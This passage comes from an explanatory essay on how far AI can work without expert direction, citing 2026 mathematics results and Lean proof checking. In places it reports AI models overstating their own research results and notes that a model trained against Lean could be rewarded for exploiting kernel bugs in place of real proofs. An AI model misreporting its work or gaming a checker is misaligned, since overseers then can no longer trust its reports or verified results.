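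In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found another departure from Ord's model. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, although a constant risk of failure per minute would give the longer tasks 15 times as many chances to fail. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length.

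Observers disagree somewhat about whether reliability is keeping up. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends, but a reader of the forum post *metr time horizons now 10x year* noticed that they had started to diverge for recent models. If that continues, the tasks agents attempt will lengthen faster than agents become reliable at them.

Ord's model is still a useful first approximation for a single agent working without good checks. He noticed that people's success rates fell more slowly than the AI agents' did as tasks got longer, and suggested that people may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes.

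### Models that read their own mistakes

A model's own errors can make its later answers less accurate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that required no planning. They gave each model a list matching words to numbers. On every turn they named some of the words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. Models that were nearly perfect on the first turn became less accurate as the turns went on.

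Models generally use long texts less well than short ones, which could have explained the decline. To rule this out, the researchers rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at the same late turn. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the model made. This makes sense because the model was first trained to continue text in keeping with what came before.

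Larger models were just as vulnerable, but models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided the problem. Restarting a long job from a checked summary should also help, based on the experiment, because the model doesn't reread its old mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues also saw reason for optimism in the compounding formula. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row without an error. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which a short test might barely detect, lets the model complete work ten times as long.

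*The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis (Guo, 2026), argues that training can't deliver such improvements beyond a fixed limit, because a language model's design sets the number of reasoning steps after which accuracy collapses. Guo estimates the limit at between 19 and 31 steps for twelve designs, and reports that extra training on ideal worked solutions recovered less than four percentage points of accuracy. But in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 carried out more than a thousand steps in one go. The two studies may count steps differently, but a limit this low is hard to reconcile with what current models do. Guo's evidence also concerns models working without tools, and systems that used tools did better.

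### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues avoided long chains of reasoning. They tested their system on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle where the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Their system made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model.

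For each move, the system sent the model fresh requests containing the current position, the previous move and the strategy for choosing the next one, so no record of earlier mistakes could mislead the model. It repeated the request until one answer had appeared a set number of times more than any other. It also threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were often signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

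If each vote is right with probability p, and the wrong votes all agree with one another, the chance that the right answer is the first to lead by k votes is

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k).

With p at 99% and a required lead of three, the system would choose wrongly about once in a million steps, which gives it only a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle. Raising the lead to four cuts the error rate to about one in a hundred million and raises the chance of finishing to 99%. When redundancy works, a slightly larger lead therefore makes a much longer task possible.

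The method works on this puzzle because the current position contains everything the model needs to know about the past, and because each position has one correct next move, which makes votes easy to count. Most research and management can't be divided into steps like these. Two good plans for an experiment may have nothing in common, and a third may have to be rejected because of something that happened months earlier. The researchers also supplied the strategy, so the model only carried out a known solution.

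Voting still makes errors more likely where the model's most common answer is wrong, as it would for a group of chess players who mostly fall for the same trap. If 60% of the model's answers at some step share the same false assumption, the right answer will be the first to lead by four votes only about one time in six. One such step would probably cause the whole million-move task to fail.

### When long work stays reliable

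A reliable check at the end can make up for unreliable work if the task is short enough. The first model in this section completed 200 steps only 13% of the time. With 20 independent attempts, it would succeed at least once 94% of the time, and the checker could pick out the success. On a task of 2,000 steps, each attempt has about a two-in-a-billion chance of success, which is too low for repeated attempts to be practical.

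Checks along the way solve this problem without lowering the model's error rate. Without them, the model will almost certainly fail to complete all 2,000 steps. If a checker can approve the work after every 200 steps, and the model gets up to 50 attempts at each of the ten stages, it will succeed 99% of the time.

This is why long work in programming and formal mathematics can stay reliable for much longer than a single attempt would allow. Errors build up when intermediate results can't be checked, or when every attempt starts from the same false assumption. Business strategy has both problems, since the first clear sign of an error may come years later and will be easy to explain in other ways. Running more copies of the same model would help little in such cases.

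Experts catch errors partly because they know things the model doesn't, but that knowledge often takes little expertise. An office assistant in Paris can correct the assumption about dollars without being able to produce the forecast. People may therefore be able to keep catching many invented assumptions in work they couldn't do themselves, which would contradict the strongest reading of premise 5.

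The hardest assumptions to catch will be those the whole field shares. If economists hold a false assumption about inflation and models have learned it from them, neither a second model nor a panel of experts is likely to catch it, and a forecast based on it will look sound until the actual figures are published.

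## How much of the result comes from the expert directing the AI

Experts catch errors in an AI's work and also make many of the choices along the way. Premise 2 of the sceptical argument is that AI depends on this direction. If a model surpasses every expert only because a brilliant specialist steered it, its success is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone. AI's two most famous successes in mathematics in 2026 differ greatly in how much experts directed the work. A mathematician guided Claude for months to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, while most of the hundreds of results that OpenAI published in October came from a single prompt.

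### Five jobs an expert can do

Expert direction includes at least five jobs, and a model may do some of them well and others badly. An experiment could isolate each job by changing only who does it, with the same model and computing budget.

| Job | What to change | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Specialists or the model draw up the list of problems | How highly outside specialists rate the solved ones, without knowing who chose them |
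| Proposing an approach | Runs start from an expert's plan or from the model's own | Share of problems solved |
| Discarding dead ends | An expert or the model decides at fixed intervals what to drop | Computing power used before a solution appears |
| Supplying a missing idea | The prompt includes the idea or leaves it out | Share of runs that succeed |
| Deciding when the work is done | An expert or the model marks drafts as finished | Share of finished drafts that turn out to be wrong |

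Each comparison needs many runs, because a model that solves a problem once in ten attempts could by chance succeed with an expert's help and fail without it.

Good advice about approaches and dead ends mostly shortens the search. If a proof requires ten decisions with three options each, an expert who settles five of them correctly makes the search 3^5 = 243 times smaller. A company could do without the expert by paying for the longer search, as long as a checker can recognise success. But if the right option isn't among the three the model tries, a longer search won't find it, and somebody has to supply the missing idea.

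A specialist in algorithms tested the value of such an idea in 2026, after an unreleased Anthropic model had disproved some conjectures about how fast computers can do certain matrix calculations. The specialist had long believed the conjectures were false, and had kept a student's notes on an approach that they had tried on several cases without success. Given the notes and two published papers, two of Anthropic's public models each found a disproof within half an hour. Without the notes, each model failed all three times. If the notes had made no difference, the chance that the only two successes in the eight runs would both be the runs with notes would have been 1 in 28.

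So the public models needed the idea. The unreleased model had produced its proof before the specialist found the notes, which suggests that a stronger model can come up with an idea that a weaker one has to be given. The specialist still gives the field much of the credit, because the proof drew on the field's published work and used an approach people had already thought of.

### Claude's first attempt at the Riemann hypothesis

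The Riemann hypothesis is about the inputs at which the zeta function equals zero, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all these inputs, apart from some well-understood exceptions, have a "real part" of ½.

In August 2026, staff at Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at proving the Riemann hypothesis. According to Howlett, in *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*, Claude soon gave up on the hypothesis and turned to a related question: what share of the zeta function's zeros can be proved to have a real part of ½? Mathematicians had proved this for 41.6% of the zeros, and Claude raised the share to 67.2%. It tried 650 ideas that failed, and used 60 subordinate copies of itself to check its approaches. The staff did little more than encourage it with messages such as "keep going".

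Claude therefore did most of the five jobs itself, including part of the first, because it replaced an impossible problem with a difficult one. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Howlett that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which Claude seemed to have provided. Andrew Sutherland of MIT saw evidence that AI can do research in addition to solving the specific problems people give it.

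People did more once Claude had its result. Anthropic reports that Claude offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate the findings. Two of the company's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then worked out how the result related to earlier research. Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine confirmed the result in a more intuitive way and went further, according to Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'*. He compared Claude to heavy machinery that pulls a treasure out of an archaeological site, whereas people would dig carefully to learn how it got there.

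### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

Maynard saw no way to prove the Riemann hypothesis itself with the methods of the August paper. On November 20, Alpöge announced a proof by a different method in a short note. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the note's account of who did what.

Alpöge chose the problem. In a passage quoted in Borretti's *Re: Riemann* (2026), he writes that as a student he secretly planned to work on it decades later and tried to learn every tool that might help. He also credits himself with the approach, in which he and the AI combined two very different ideas from a "toy setting" (a simplified version of the problem), and with finding the corresponding full-scale setting.

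From there, Claude supplied ideas that Alpöge had not expected. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he writes, adding that it left him in awe tens of times. His one example concerns a sum over a range of length X that picks out the primes and their powers. The proof repeatedly applies an operation called a theta lift, and each use stands in for a feature that is easy to find in a related, already solved problem but hard to find among the whole numbers. Claude proposed a chain of √X of these operations, or a thousand if X were a million.

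Alpöge seems to have done little to tidy the result. He released it only as Lean code, which let other people confirm it without following the argument. He said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later called this figure a joke and that the true length is about 60,000 pages. Alpöge added that he had been "yoloing a lot" and that most of it was probably unnecessary. An expert who closely controlled every step would probably have produced something shorter.

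The note's timeline begins on October 6, when OpenAI announced a result on "Stepanov determinants" and released hundreds of AI-written papers, and ends on November 16 with a proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. The decisive work therefore took about six weeks, although Alpöge and Claude had worked together for longer. The proof derives from an argument by Stepanov, so OpenAI's model may have provided part of the starting point.

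The account comes from one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude and writes about the model with great affection. But his claim that the model overtook him is more credible because it reduces his own credit for solving the most famous problem in mathematics.

Comparing Claude's August and November attempts to prove the Riemann hypothesis doesn't show how much the expert contributed. Claude failed in August with only encouragement and succeeded in November with an expert's guidance, but OpenAI's October results appeared between the two attempts, and Claude may also have improved or had far more computing power. A fair test would give the November model the October papers and the same computing power, with only encouragement from people.

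The number theorist Persiflage (2026) writes in the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH* that Alpöge has perhaps been better than anyone else at getting new theorems out of AI, but that it is unclear how much of that comes from skill and how much from access to better models and more computing power. The post first compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book containing the proof and takes it off the shelf. After a reader objected, Persiflage agreed that the comparison gave Alpöge too little agency, and admitted not knowing how to judge his achievement.

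### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

OpenAI's October release is stronger evidence of what AI can do without an expert directing it. Häggström (2026), in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, describes the release's 722 papers, grouped under 372 headings. They include solutions to several problems in percolation theory, which studies how connections spread through random networks. Häggström worked hard on these problems in the 1990s and early 2000s but did not solve them.

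Mowshowitz reported in an October post, *New Math from OpenAI*, that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model solved or made progress on 372 (about 9%). Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that Quanta Magazine contrasted this method with Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work.

When the model gets only one prompt, it has to propose the approach, discard the dead ends and find the missing ideas by itself. People still decide which problems to try and which results to publish.

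Choosing the problems required little foresight here, because OpenAI could tolerate being wrong about nine in ten. A mathematician who spent two years on each problem and solved one in ten would have two results after a forty-year career. This is why experts value a good sense of which problems are ready to be solved. A company that can try thousands of problems at once needs this sense much less, although it still relies on the mathematicians who posed the problems and made clear what would count as a solution.

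Choosing what to publish gets harder as the success rate falls. Suppose a model claims to have solved all 4,000 problems, 372 of its solutions are correct, and the reviewers wrongly accept one in twenty of the other 3,628. They would publish about 181 false solutions along with the 372 correct ones, so about a third of the published solutions would be wrong. If half of the model's solutions had been correct, the same reviewers would publish 100 false solutions and 2,000 correct ones, and fewer than one in twenty would be wrong. A proof checker can do the sorting when a result comes with code in Lean. Otherwise experts still have a lot of sorting to do, and the 9% figure doesn't measure that work.

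A short prompt can also start a large operation directed by software. *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) summarises OpenAI's account of how, in September, it solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The successful group of about 10,000 agents ran for 88 hours, equivalent to roughly a hundred years of continuous work by one agent. Different groups explored different versions of the problem, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, combined their findings and shared them between groups, a job the senior professor often does in a human research group.

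Expert ideas can enter such a run even if no one advises the AI during it. Shepherd reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster publicly questioned whether private sessions he and Alpöge had held with Codex had informed OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. If so, the run was less independent of experts than it looked.

All these results also depend on mathematics that people published long ago. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* cites the mathematician Tim Gowers, who observed that an OpenAI model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" to disprove a geometry conjecture in May. He still thought it right that nobody had credited a person with the solution. Human experts build on earlier work too, so a model's use of the literature isn't evidence that it needs an expert to direct it. That use belongs under premise 1, on learning from experts.

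### Could Claude have done it alone?

Two days after Alpöge's announcement, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026) that many people had misread it. He calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but writes that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have done it without a person. An exceptionally talented mathematician had guided the work for months. Marcus quotes Christian Szegedy, a pioneer of AI for mathematics, as saying that Alpöge had "made all the right (life) choices at the right time".

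Marcus also thinks the method will not spread far. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds of people or more built over several years. Medicine and business have nothing like it. He compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which was remarkable but did not generalise to much else.

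Alpöge's note supports the claim that his guidance mattered, and so does Claude's failure in August. Quanta Magazine writes that the result, unlike other recent ones from AI, seems to have required its human guide's expertise. But even if this attempt depended on his guidance, Claude might have found a suitable approach without it after a much longer search, or from a different starting point. Marcus writes that, as far as he has heard, the proof has introduced no new techniques or concepts, though few people had been able to study it by then. His account is hard to reconcile with Alpöge's description of the ideas in the toy setting as new, and one of them as "shocking".

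Yates (2026) reads the same event very differently in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. He expects people to look back on it as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken them in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. He compares it to Move 37, AlphaGo's move against Lee Sedol that astonished professional Go players. Alpöge's description supports Marcus on the first stage, when a leading specialist found the place to start, and Yates on the last, when Claude surpassed that specialist at developing the argument.

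Mowshowitz emphasises how wrong the forecasts of the result were. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for a proof was in the 2040s as recently as July, and still around 2035 just before the announcement. A claim about what current AI can't do without an expert may therefore be true now but soon out of date. Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to work for "anything you can definitely test". Marcus also ties the method to reliable checking, but he and Yudkowsky disagree about how much of the world people can test that way. Yudkowsky's main worry is that it includes research on AI itself.

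The forecasts also show what Alpöge contributed by choosing the problem. When someone asked Claude how likely such an effort was to succeed within 40 days, it put the chance at 0.05%. A model choosing problems by that estimate would have worked on something else. Most experts would have too, since according to Howlett, serious mathematicians generally regarded the Riemann hypothesis as a waste of their time. A model trained to choose problems as experts do would therefore probably have passed over the problem too.

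### How much AI research runs without direction

AI companies have measured how far their own research depends on people, and outside groups have tested individual parts of the work. OpenAI's 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks covers only the work done after someone has chosen a task and decided to give it to an agent. The rate will rise if researchers hand over only tasks that suit an agent, and fall if they respond to better agents by giving them harder ones. They are handing over a great deal, with the median researcher using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year.

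Anthropic tried to measure direction more directly in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, estimating that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work that Claude led. Anthropic's own models also produced the ratings, and they might exaggerate Claude's role. A constant exaggeration could make the 26% too high, but it couldn't easily explain such a steep rise.

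*TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), comes closest to the experiments in the table above. They gave eight open-ended AI research tasks to Claude Opus 5.5 and to 24 recruited experts. The model or the expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments, which separates the choice of experiments from programming skill. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power as the best human attempt on each task. At that ratio, the model would need 100 hours of computing to reach a result that took the expert 230. Since December 2025, the models' efficiency has doubled about every three months.

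This result is more impressive because the comparison was with the best attempt on each task rather than with the average expert. But eight tasks are a small sample, and the recruited experts may not include the strongest people in the field. Jaffe and Sherburn also set the tasks, so their test covers proposing approaches and discarding dead ends but not deciding what is worth studying.

Models have done much worse at inventing something new. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to find a training method as good as one that humans had recently invented and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' reports also overstated their results, so an expert relying on them would have stopped the work too early.

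Epoch AI tested only one invention, which may have been unusually hard to find or partly the result of luck. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but their training data already included information about the human method, so their results are weak evidence about invention. Researchers can use a discovery for this kind of test only until it enters the models' training data, which makes progress hard to track.

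In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two whole research projects. The questions came from unpublished research, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering, and did it well, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. Those researchers may have preferred work that resembled their own. Two projects are also too few to estimate a success rate, and the study, from July, predates the newest models.

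In these studies, agents do best at carrying out work that someone has defined and at choosing experiments when the goal is clear. They do worst at inventing methods and judging whether their results are good enough. In the Riemann proof, by contrast, Claude's most impressive contribution was its inventive ideas. Easier checking may explain part of the difference. A model can try out a step in a proof by reasoning about it, and Lean can test the final version, whereas testing each new training method requires an experiment that takes substantial resources and may give an ambiguous result.

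### Whether the need for direction will last

The need for expert direction seems to be shrinking rather than fixed, at least in mathematics and in research tasks with a clear goal. It has fallen on every measure that anyone has taken more than once. In mathematics, a single prompt was enough for hundreds of open problems. The October release makes the dispute about the Riemann proof less important to the sceptical argument. Even if Marcus is right that Claude could not have produced that proof without Alpöge, other models had already solved problems that experts had failed to solve, without an expert guiding each step.

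The expert's share of the result may keep shrinking but never reach zero. If agents took over nine-tenths of a company's research but never learned to choose its questions, the company would still depend entirely on people to choose them. None of the repeated measurements tracks the choice of questions, and the poor results on invention come from tests that were run only once, so they can't show a trend.

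Some critics now treat the choice of questions as the real test. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) describes a fellow researcher who told him that AI lacks genuine creativity because it has never come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. The bar is also far too high for judging whether AI matches the best experts, since hardly any living mathematician has posed a question that good. A fairer test would be whether a model can pose questions that specialists find as worthwhile as those of the best people in the field. Claude's change of problem in August is a small sign that it might, although mathematicians had already asked the question it chose.

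A person can direct a model towards a result that the person could not reach alone. This contradicts premise 5, that nobody can direct work above the level of the best experts. Riemann posed his hypothesis without being able to prove it, and Alpöge chose a fruitful approach without foreseeing how Claude would complete it. Directing a model becomes difficult when the person can no longer tell which of its lines of work are making progress. In mathematics, a proof checker can at least show when one of them has succeeded.

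## How a mathematical result is certified when no expert can follow it

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody could explain from beginning to end. Even Alpöge could not, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026). A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its library, mathlib, announced that they had full confidence in the proof. Computers checked the reasoning, and experts checked that it led to the right theorem. Premise 4 of the sceptical argument, that experts certify what AI produces, implies that this proof should have stayed in doubt because no expert could follow it.

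### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians usually certify a proof by reading it. Published proofs leave out most of the small steps, and readers fill them in, which becomes unreliable when a proof is very long. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. After several years of checking, the referees were only 99% certain it was correct.

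Hales turned to formal proof, in which a computer checks every step against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human labour and came to about 500,000 lines, as Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. In 2026 Claude wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and it is 26 times as long as the Kepler proof.

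In Lean, a theorem's statement and its proof are separate pieces of code. The statement is a claim that can be true or false, such as "for every natural number n, n + 0 = n". The proof gives the steps that lead to the statement from axioms and earlier theorems. Both usually draw on mathlib, which by Hales's count contains nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions. A proof can cite any of these theorems instead of proving them again. The definitions fix what a statement means, so a theorem about "prime numbers" is about primes only if the definition of "prime" is right.

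A small program called the kernel then checks the proof. Suppose the library contains a theorem that every multiple of 4 is even, and a proof uses it to conclude that 12 is even. The kernel puts 12 into the theorem to get "if 12 is a multiple of 4, then 12 is even". It accepts the conclusion only if the proof also establishes that 12 is a multiple of 4, exactly as the condition requires. Lean treats a statement as a type, the programmer's word for a category of data, and a proof as an object of that type. A faulty step therefore fails in the same way as a program that passes a word to a function that takes a number.

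Only the kernel has to be reliable. The way an AI finds a proof doesn't affect whether the steps are valid, even if it succeeds by luck, by a method nobody understands or after a million failures. Other programmers have also written their own kernels. Lean (2026) lists versions in several programming languages, because a disagreement between two kernels can reveal a bug in one of them.

### Buzzard's four questions

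Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, writes the blog Xena. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) sets out four questions that people should ask before they trust a theorem because an AI has proved it in Lean:

1. Does the formal statement match the one that mathematicians have in mind?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not a different one?
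4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean?

Buzzard uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how a formal statement can fail to match the intended one. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. He gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but allows a, b and c to be any natural numbers. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. It still compiles, because compiling only confirms that a statement makes grammatical sense.

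This mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement if the kernel works properly. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be at least 3 and at most 2, Lean would accept a very short proof, because no number meets both conditions.

AI-written proofs can be too large to compile on an ordinary computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine quickly ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also isolated the code from the rest of his own computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files.

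Code can also compile and prove something other than what its title suggests. For example, a file might define "RiemannHypothesis" to mean 1 = 1. Lean's Comparator tool guards against this. A person writes a short "challenge" file that contains only the intended statement and relies only on mathlib, and the tool checks that the long proof establishes exactly that statement. According to Lean's documentation, the guarantee assumes, among other things, that the kernel is correct and that the code under test can't escape from its sandbox.

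### The kernel bugs of 2026

That assumption about the kernel failed in the summer of 2026. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug in the kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan turned the disproof into a short proof of "False", a statement that can never be true. In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a false one, so the bug could have been used to prove anything. The developers released a fix within about an hour of the report, according to a passage that the forum user skybrian quoted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

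Using several kernels helped only partly. According to Lean's release notes for July 2026, a proof could exploit the bug even when people used Comparator. The independent kernel nanoda did not have this bug but had another, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Lean's release notes for August 2026 describe further bugs, some of which OpenAI's internal models had helped to find or exploit. At least one bogus proof also got past nanoda. Independently written checkers can share a mistake, much as different language models do.

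A model that learns by trial and error against Lean would earn the same reward for exploiting a bug as for finding a proof. Joachim Breitner, who develops Lean checkers, writes in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. But models had become very good at finding such bugs, so he built a checker called con-leche that comes with a proof of its own correctness. If the set theory used in that proof is sound, con-leche can't accept a proof of a false statement. People then have to take much less on trust, but they still have to trust set theory, the computer, and the formal description of what the checker should do.

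Some bugs lie outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that the security company found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. When Lean cut a one-character piece out of a text at an extremely distant position, its logical rules gave an empty text, but the faster compiled version gave the whole text. The company used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, and here the list contained an extra one that amounted to trusting the compiler, so anyone who read it would have had reason to be suspicious.

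### Certifying the Riemann proof

The proof that Alpöge released has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, with no comments. Someone who read one line per second without sleeping would finish in about 197 days. The written version, at about 60,000 pages, would be no easier to referee.

The statement, however, takes only a couple of lines, and it was in mathlib before the proof existed. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces it. In words, it is that for every complex number s, if

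- ζ(s) = 0,
- s is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, and
- s is not 1,

then the real part of s is ½. The even negative numbers are the well-understood exceptions. The condition about 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, whereas a function in Lean has to return something for every input. A number theorist can check all of this in minutes, given some knowledge of Lean and of how mathlib defines the zeta function.

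The other checks needed computers, and volunteers ran most of them within two days. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published on November 21, answers all four of Buzzard's questions in the proof's favour. Experts in Lean and number theory vetted the statement. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, a file that contains only the logical steps and can't run malicious code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly mathlib's statement. Several kernels accepted the proof, including con-leche and another checker with its own proof of correctness.

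The bugs of the summer don't seem to undermine this result. Alpöge's code uses Lean 4.33.1, which already contained the kernel fixes of July and August. That version still had the bug that Trail of Bits found, but Sutherland's checks show that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof therefore doesn't rely on the compiler the way the false proof of Fermat's theorem did. On a large computer, con-leche checked nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems in only 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

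The communities' statement lists Lean's own kernel among the programs that had accepted the exported proof. Maier reports, however, that the kernel had accepted all the files one by one but had not finished its runs on the export by the morning of November 22. This discrepancy soon became unimportant because on November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of exactly the same statements. It has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Comparator and six kernels had accepted it by the next day.

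Not everyone accepts this as certification. The Association for Human Mathematics, in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), objected that no mathematician could confirm "with full certainty" that the proof was correct. The statement came out about three hours before the Lean and Mathlib communities published theirs, so it could not take their results into account. And no long proof offers full certainty, as the referees of the Kepler conjecture found. Andrew Sutherland, who ran many of the checks, told Scientific American that the chance of anything "fishy" was "approximately zero". A proof this long would deserve much less confidence if only people had read it.

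It is harder to answer the association's objection that no human being can reasonably claim to be responsible for the proof, or to understand it. The experts who signed off on the statement and ran the checkers took responsibility for the claim that the theorem is true, but none of them can take responsibility for the argument.

### Where experts still have to read

The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case, because its statement is short and people had already written it in Lean. By contrast, Xena reports that 290 of the theorems in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code, and that for about 38 of them, or one in eight, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its code proves only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, an impressive result that falls short of the conjecture.

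OpenAI had not claimed that the code always covered the main theorem. But someone who knew only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have trusted the wrong result. Buzzard adds that for many of the other papers, nobody had worked through all four questions by mid-November. He had no reason to expect failures, but those theorems did not yet have the kind of certificate the Riemann proof has.

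Some statements are also long. The Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, uses concepts that mathlib doesn't yet define, and one attempt to state it in Lean relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on definitions that take up about 5,600 lines of an AI-written library, including those of the 26 "sporadic" groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully.

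He considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement of the theorem is right. If the code had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false and nobody could have proved it. This reasoning rules out only mistakes that make the theorem false. A definition of "simple group" that accidentally excluded some groups would have made the theorem easier to prove, so somebody still has to read the definitions.

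How to define some theories in physics is a research question. On October 26, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Mathematicians have proposed several lists of conditions for such a theory. A proof checker can confirm that a construction meets the conditions written in its input file, but an expert must judge whether a theory that meets them is the one physicists mean.

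A committee of five outside experts accepted the Yang–Mills proof in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also objected that the earlier human work behind it had not been properly credited, a problem no proof checker could have detected. The proof settles half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

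### Formal proofs that don't match the written ones

Many of these results come as a paper for people and Lean code for computers. An AI often translates the paper into the code, a process called autoformalisation. Checking the code doesn't certify the paper, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. Their practical examples and their theorem about the limits of translation support quite different conclusions.

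In one example, the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a faulty proof into Lean. The theorem, which is true, was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The model found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a proof that Lean accepted. This made the theorem certain, but the error in the written proof remained.

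Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. In one place, the paper's stated bound on a quantity uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding code needs five. In another, the code proves a different bound by a different method. The researchers accept that Lean shows the final theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the paper's argument is wrong, only that the code doesn't verify it. Readers who want to learn from the paper or reuse its intermediate results therefore have to check it as they would any other paper.

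Their worst example involves errors in the translated statements. In the spring of 2026, researchers at Meta announced that they had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, and reported translating 56% of the target statements in one of them. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, could not find a translated statement in that book without a fatal error. The researchers had checked whether the translations were faithful mainly by asking other AI models.

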